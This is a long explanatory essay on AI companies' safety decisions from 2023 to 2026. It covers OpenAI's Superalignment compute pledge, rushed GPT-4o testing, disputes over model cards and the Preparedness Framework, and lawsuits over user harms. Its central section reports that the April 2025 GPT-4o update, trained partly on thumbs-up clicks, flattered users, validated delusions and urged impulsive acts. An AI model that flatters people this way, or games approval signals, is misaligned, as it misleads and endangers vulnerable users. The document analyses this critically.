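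Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The team lasted a little over ten months. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, the team should have received about 17 units on the first reading, a little over 4 on the second and perhaps 1 or 2 on the third. The 20% also applied only to what the company had in July 2023. If its computing power later grew tenfold, even the most generous reading would have given the team only 2% of the new total.

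Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. It received far less in OpenAI's regular computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly meetings, but managers routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

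Giving the team less than 20% in the first ten months did not necessarily break the promise, because only the strictest reading required that much so soon. The refusals count more against OpenAI. Chips were scarce and every team wanted more, but a company that meant to honour the pledge later could have started catching up by granting some of the requests. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which was the obvious recipient. In the original post, OpenAI had promised the computing power to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. People close to OpenAI had generally understood that the promise was to the team, and US senators later asked whether the company still planned to keep it.

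The public pledge of 20% was a large decision. Managers then made small ones as they answered each request for chips, so the team could get less than it was promised without anyone cancelling the pledge.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five backed Leike's account and said that shortages got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. A sixth said the team had struggled from the beginning, which could also be true. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about chips. He lost that influence by voting against Altman, so the directors' attempt to strengthen oversight of OpenAI weakened its main long-term safety team.

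### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024, the day after it launched GPT-4o. Leike resigned within days. In posts on X, he complained that OpenAI now put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

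Rosie Campbell testified in 2026 that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her AGI readiness team and Superalignment, according to Local News Matters. For Superalignment, the earlier date in the May 2024 articles is more reliable, because reporters wrote them within days of the event. Campbell may have been thinking of what remained of the group, or the court reporter may have merged two events. Her account of her own team fits other evidence, since its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, had resigned in October 2024 and said that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, meaning AI as capable as a person in all areas. OpenAI let members of the readiness team look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell found none that would let her do the work she wanted to do, and left.

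Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it was moving the researchers into its main research arm. One argument for the reorganisation is that safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can influence it earlier, whereas a separate team's papers are easy to ignore. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers in a larger department have no separate budget, and nobody whose main job is to defend one. According to AIwire, most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined Superalignment in 2023, so there was no older group left to take over.

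Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike by calling for more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. They wrote of a "very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". The change was reasonable, but OpenAI had just squeezed testing of its newest model into a week.

Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, who had led the work on ChatGPT. Much of the expertise therefore stayed in the field, but OpenAI lost a group that worked on safety inside the company and had access to its best models.

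The episode had no direct victims, because the team was preparing for systems that did not yet exist. Its effect was that members did not do some of their research, or did it later elsewhere. They published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of chips had held back more ambitious ideas. The public record may be thin because departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that the company had never used it and that he was "genuinely embarrassed".

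### One week for GPT-4o

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a preparedness team to test new models for catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Under a new procedure, testers produced a scorecard of risks, and a Safety Advisory Group read it and advised the company's leaders. GPT-4o was the first big launch to go through this procedure.

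The Washington Post investigated the testing in an article also carried by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers completed all the tests in one week. Before they started, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The Washington Examiner summarized the investigation in *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024), dated 12 July, two months after the launch.

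An anonymous member of the preparedness team gave a more favourable account. In April he saw that time would be tight and went to company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing was "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach.

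Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied that it had skimped on safety work, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to keep its commitments to the White House, had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* adds that the voice feature, which many users had expected immediately, was by then due in the autumn.

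The fallback plan makes the party seem less reckless, because OpenAI could have kept the 13 May date and launched a different model if GPT-4o had failed its tests. But the plan depended on a few advisers spotting problems in results they had little time to read, and on leaders being willing to swap models days before a public event. Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the accounts mentions an alarming result. The rush seems to have made the tests less thorough, but there is no sign that a known danger was hidden because of it.

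### From six months to a few days

Testing times had shortened further by April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days with its newest models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The newest model was o3, and insiders blamed the shorter tests on competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

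These figures do not all measure the same thing. The six months for GPT-4 covered all its testing before release. The week for GPT-4o covered only the catastrophic-risk tests on the final version, which the team ran after testing an earlier version and rehearsing. Saying that OpenAI cut the same tests from 26 weeks to one is therefore misleading, although testers of these models clearly thought they needed more time.

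Testing time matters most for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A fixed set of questions can run overnight, but people need time to explore what a model can do. Somebody who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In an invented example, a team takes 60 days on average to find a certain flaw and has the same chance of finding it each day. It has an 11% chance of finding the flaw within a week and a 95% chance within six months. With ten times as many testers working in parallel, the chance within a week rises to 69%. More staff and automated tests can partly make up for a shorter testing period, but they help less when testers have to learn from one result before they can think of the next test.

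Testers can also start before a model is finished. OpenAI has described giving outside testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development, and versions with fewer safeguards. Starting early gives testers more time, but the final model may behave differently from the copy they tested.

A long testing period is of limited use if the company deploys the model before it ends. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on a version of GPT-4 in February 2023, weeks before OpenAI released the model, and users encountered the chatbot's Sydney persona. For o3, the reports describe worried testers and a higher chance of missing a problem, but they do not link the shorter tests to any harm.

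### What the lawsuits allege about the launch date

Relatives of people who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT have sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that Altman moved the GPT-4o launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Justice Law makes much the same allegation in a press release about several other suits.

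The most detailed account of how OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's launch is in the June 2026 complaint by Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter Alice died in July 2025. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in 2024. They say that Altman learned Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, ordered a launch for 13 May and "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time.

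A complaint is one side's opening account and is much weaker evidence than testimony. The Washington Post's sources confirmed this complaint's claims that leaders set the date and that testers had to rush. But Carrier's lawyers cite no source for the claim that Altman overruled anyone, and it does not appear in the newspaper's investigation. There, the preparedness team's representative describes agreeing on a plan with leaders in April. The lawyers also apply to GPT-4o a tester's remark that the shorter testing was "reckless", but in City AM's account the tester was talking about OpenAI's newer models in 2025.

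In its response to the Raine suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, as 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported. In a public statement, OpenAI said that the family's complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

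Even if Altman did move the date, the one week of rushed testing is hard to connect to these deaths. Those tests covered catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Six months of them would have shown little about how GPT-4o treats a distressed person who talks to it every day. A later launch might have left time to test for that, but only if someone had thought to do it.

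The dates in the Carrier complaint weaken the connection further. Alice began using GPT-4o when it became the default model in May 2024, and her mother's lawyers write that ChatGPT kept replying to her appropriately throughout that year. They blame the later change in its replies on updates to the model, including the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. By their account, the choices that mattered most to Alice were about how OpenAI changed a model it had already released.

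## April 2025: the ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The April 2025 update that Alice Carrier's lawyers blame was in use for less than a week. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday because it had made ChatGPT flatter people absurdly. The company published two accounts of the mistake within days. In November, a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), added much that OpenAI had left out. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

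OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. By its own account, it expected this one to be fairly subtle, so it made no formal announcement. Altman did post on the day of the release that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

### A reward for being liked

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small adjustments to a model separately and then combine them. In April they combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

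Those clicks are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people often click as soon as they have read an answer, before they have tried the advice. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up, and the business may fail a year later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without being better, and the new signal made anyone who clicked a button an evaluator.

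OpenAI said its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. In its early assessment, the April changes had together weakened that signal's influence. This can happen even if the main signal is unchanged, because training combines the scores and each new one reduces the main signal's share of the total.

In an invented example, a user asks whether to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. One team adds a score based on newer ratings from people who happen to like warm answers, and another team adds a score based on clicks. Each new score is 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one, and counts for 20% of the total.

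| Scores used in training | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal (80%) and fresher ratings (20%) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal (80%) and clicks (20%) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal (60%), fresher ratings (20%) and clicks (20%) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Either team could test its own change alone, find that the frank answer still scored higher, and truthfully report no problem. But once the fresher ratings are in place, adding the clicks puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. Training repeats this comparison over a great many answers, so the finished model can flatter people much more often than such a small lead suggests.

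Employees told the Times that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That fits OpenAI's account, though OpenAI blamed several changes. OpenAI also said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the same model without the click signal, which would have tested the cause directly. The clicks are still the most likely main cause, because both accounts single them out and people tend to like being flattered.

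### The testers who said it felt off

The engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In early 2023 Nick Turley had OpenAI hire an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that this was "controversial at the time", because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and Turley was overseeing the update.

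HH's win in the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, and its A/B tests counted those clicks too, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to please people will tend to do well on a test of whether it pleases them, even if it doesn't help them. An A/B test also reports averages. If 100,000 people took part and 0.15% of them were in a fragile state, all 150 could have been harmed without noticeably changing the average rating, and some might have given the new version the highest rating.

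Before launch, HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to one member, the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI described a vaguer warning than the employees did. It wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody had explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing of this update. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be literally true if the testers used the word sycophancy on Slack but left it out of their formal feedback. OpenAI had a reason to make the warning seem vague, and the employees, who spoke months later, had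 a reason to remember it as clear. In both accounts, the testers had doubts and OpenAI launched the model anyway.

The testers had no measurement to back them up, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. This surprised some AI experts. In 2021 a researcher had described the danger of models that pursue human approval above all else, and in 2022 Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not made their work part of the launch process. So whoever made the decision chose good numbers from users over a few colleagues' impressions. Neither OpenAI nor the Times has named that person.

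OpenAI could easily have held HH back. The previous version was already running, and the company could have kept it for a few more weeks while the testers worked out what bothered them, or chosen another of the finalists. Waiting would have delayed some improvements, but no launch event or contract is known to have depended on the date.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, took OpenAI's account as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes". In this case, though, the testers' vibes were right and the statistics were misleading. This doesn't show that testers' hunches are generally reliable, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the Model Behavior team has disliked a version that turned out to be fine. If the team objected to half of all updates, the company would have learned very little from its objection to HH.

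### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, which they could do quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. Altman posted on Tuesday that the update had been removed for free users and should be removed for paying users later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation that night, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI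 rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI publicly described its behaviour as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH, but GG was still sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have restored a version from before GG, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

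This second choice received far less attention than the first but probably affected people for much longer. HH was the default for four or five days, while GPT-4o stayed the default until August. The Times describes GPT-4o acting as a yes-man for some people throughout the spring and summer. The outcry over HH may have made GG seem like a solution.

### Harm from HH, and from the versions around it

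The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died. ChatGPT told a young mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, and a New York accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and that he should warn national security agencies.

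HH can't have been responsible for most of this. Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails in March, weeks before HH came out, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails had drawn the company's attention to this new behaviour. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

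GG and HH together were the default for a little over four months, from late March to early August. If the 50 crises had been spread evenly over that period, HH's few days would account for one or two of them. Even if HH was ten times as dangerous per day as GG, it would account for about 12, and most of the cases would still involve other versions. This is only a rough illustration, because the Times has not published dates for all its cases and some may fall outside the period.

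It is harder to say how many of these crises ChatGPT caused. It has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have a breakdown in any given week even if it played no part. In the worst cases, the chatbot's messages are evidence that it contributed, because they added details to a delusion or encouraged people to act on one. The statistical evidence is weaker. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them unhappy, or people who were already unhappy may have used it more.

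OpenAI had reason to worry about this years earlier. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's models, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Others at the company argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users had been foreseen.

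The lawsuits also concern GPT-4o over a longer period. Adam Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out. His parents sued on 26 August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In 2026 a California court combined a dozen such cases. The lawyers' request described eight of them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Raine was the youngest, and the other four died in the summer of 2025. Alice Carrier, whose mother sued later, died that July.

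So none of the six was using HH when they died. HH could still have affected those who used it in late April, for example by deepening a habit or a belief, but their families would have to show that from the conversations. Their cases against GPT-4o as a whole do not depend on showing this. *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o and does not single out one update.

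OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. These are estimates of how many users show such signs, not how many ChatGPT harmed, and they can't be added together because the groups overlap.

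These figures are based on what people wrote, regardless of what caused their distress. OpenAI made the estimates after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they do not measure the effect of HH or GG. The company also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its system flags some people wrongly. The estimates do show how many people in distress a small change to the default model can reach.

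Altman has written that serious problems can occur "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, because by some estimates 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Both claims can be true, because many more people are vulnerable than show signs of a crisis in any one week.

### The new launch rules

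In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing this based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If OpenAI had followed that rule in April, it would probably not have released HH.

OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would let volunteers try early versions before some launches, announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations. The company had concluded that no launch was "small". It wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier.

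The first big test of these promises was GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default in August 2025. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April, but it measured sycophancy in GPT-5, and its *GPT-5 System Card* listed a reduction among the model's main improvements. The forum post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the card's figures. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

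*GPT-5s Are Alive* also objects that if developers train a model against flattery that people can spot, it may learn to flatter them in ways they don't notice, which would be more dangerous in the long run. In an example from Cheng (2025), a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that they did what was right for them. A test that looks for agreement would not flag this reply, because it disagrees with the user, even though it tells them what they hoped to hear. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark for this kind of flattery in open-ended advice, GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence that it reduced blatant flattery, but weaker evidence about the subtle kind.

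In October OpenAI updated GPT-5 again and added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. It reported that the updated model gave the desired kind of answer 92% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the August version. That comparison exaggerates the progress because, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* explains, the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a more modest improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers in conversations about mental health, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

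Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. It was better at detecting mental health problems and at giving specific advice, but it could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This was a serious gap, because the people in the Times's worst cases had talked to ChatGPT for hours a day. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

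### Code Orange

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and OpenAI had already brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

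OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company looked at whether people came back because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is often true, since people abandon tools that don't work. But HH had also brought people back more often. OpenAI could set a target for daily users without asking anyone to make the model more flattering, but a team under pressure to meet that target would again have a reason to prefer whichever version brought people back most often. The team would need another test to tell a useful model from a flattering one. OpenAI lacked such tests in April but had them by October.

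The pressure grew in December, when Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported in The Wall Street Journal that he was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. It also said he wanted "better use of user signals", which Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took to mean that OpenAI would chase engagement even if that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. That is possible, but the phrase could also refer to users' long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI had promised after HH to weigh heavily. By February 2026 ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to Business Today's *After code red, OpenAI sees 10% ChatGPT growth* (2026).

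The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that OpenAI did not undo its improvements to win those users. In a test that the BBC described in May, GPT-5.2 was among the models more likely to lead a user away from delusional thinking. The result is weak evidence of whether OpenAI follows its launch rule, because the company could have produced a better model without ever letting a tester's unease stop a release. There is no publicly known case of OpenAI holding back a ChatGPT update because a tester was uneasy about it.

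On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over what they called unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was manipulating users and building dependency. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds, and Texas followed with a suit that also named Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

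HH supports part of the states' argument, because OpenAI tracked how often people came back and launched a version that did well on that measure despite its own testers' doubts. But a company deliberately trying to make people dependent would hardly have withdrawn that version within days and published an account of its mistakes. GG may give the states a better argument, because OpenAI restored it for hundreds of millions of people even though Altman had called it too sycophantic.

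## 2025: names, defaults and single lines of instruction

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users required OpenAI to retrain the model. Companies could also change what the public got, or what it could learn about a model, without any training. That spring and summer, Google called a new model experimental. OpenAI said that one of its new models was not a frontier model, and later changed ChatGPT's default model overnight. Someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited a chatbot's instructions before dawn.

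### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three promises that the omission seemed to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading labs had agreed to report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover dangerous capabilities, limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

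Google told reporters that this was an experimental release to gather feedback, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

Calling the model an experiment was a poor excuse. The White House promise covered major public releases, and Google's boasts about benchmarks brought the model under it. Google opened the model to free users within a week, so the experiment wasn't small. Google had also called Bard an experiment in 2023, and Jen Gennai argued then that the label left reviewers with no say over its launch.

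Still, publishing a model card late is less serious than skipping the tests. If Google's statement was true, its own staff had the results before the launch, and a card would mainly have let outsiders check them. Google did not answer the question of whether any government had tested the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI safety institute. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that nobody would sell a car or a plane first and look into its safety later. Her comparison applies better to a company that skips its tests than to one that publishes the results late, and nobody has linked the delay to any harm.

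OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on Monday 14 April, at first only through its API. It told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI had a better argument than Google, because it had models stronger than GPT-4.1 and the 2023 promise covered only models that went beyond the state of the art. But GPT-4.1 beat some of the company's existing models at programming. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a benchmark of real software problems. Whether GPT-4.1 was at the frontier therefore depended on whether one compared overall ability or skill at a particular job, and OpenAI itself chose which to compare.

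A month later, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users. It never issued a system card for GPT-4.1, and TechCrunch (2025) reported that researchers had accused the company of lowering its standards of transparency. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which it had released two days after GPT-4.1. In May, it did open a web page of safety test scores.

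The trouble with OpenAI's reasoning is that harm depends on how many people use a model as well as on how capable it is. HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, came out less than two weeks after GPT-4.1. It was not a frontier model by OpenAI's standard, and a rule that asks for documents only at the frontier would have missed it too. (OpenAI was not punctual with its more advanced products either. It had published the card for Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports, weeks after launching it that winter.)

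Some laws now leave companies less choice. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is about 300 times as many as GPT-3's training took.

### When the rating decides the safeguards

By 2026 the arguments over labels were about safeguards as well as documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on catastrophic risks, rates models on several dangers, and a rating of High or Critical requires particular precautions. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Altman said was the first to be rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI also treated it as High for biology, but not for AI self-improvement (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026).

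The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the cybersecurity rating required. These were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it could also work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

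OpenAI may have been right about the risk. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in its tests and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But it also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It was also a bad time to clarify a rule, because OpenAI explained what its policy required in the same report it used to justify the launch. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

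A similar dispute followed over the higher rating, Critical, which would require safeguards before development could continue. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin as saying that a model OpenAI was already using internally looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that rating for Astra, an upcoming model. It slowed development, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and promised more tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

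OpenAI had treated uncertainty in opposite ways. In February it went without the extra safeguards because its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, but in August it added precautions because its tests had not ruled out critical abilities. If evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, the company does nothing extra under the first approach and acts under the second. A sentence about whether danger or safety must be proved can therefore matter more than a month of testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

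### The day GPT-4o disappeared from the menu

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. In its system card, OpenAI named successors for most of the old models, with gpt-5-main replacing GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking replacing o3, which reasoned at length before answering. ChatGPT would now usually pick between the two for each question, so people would no longer face a long list of confusing names. OpenAI also had a safety reason for the change, since GPT-5 flattered people less.

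Many users were furious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some felt they had lost a friend. Others were angry because they had built habits and prompts around a model that OpenAI had removed without notice. The software that chose between models also failed for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was.

Altman said on 8 August that paying users could keep GPT-4o, and by 12 August it was back in their model menu. Free users stayed on GPT-5. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake, and he promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

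Launching GPT-5 was one of OpenAI's biggest decisions of the year, but removing the older models from ChatGPT's menu on the same day was a small one. The company could have kept GPT-4o there for a few months, as it did for developers using the API. It backed down within five days, which suggests that nobody had expected much resistance.

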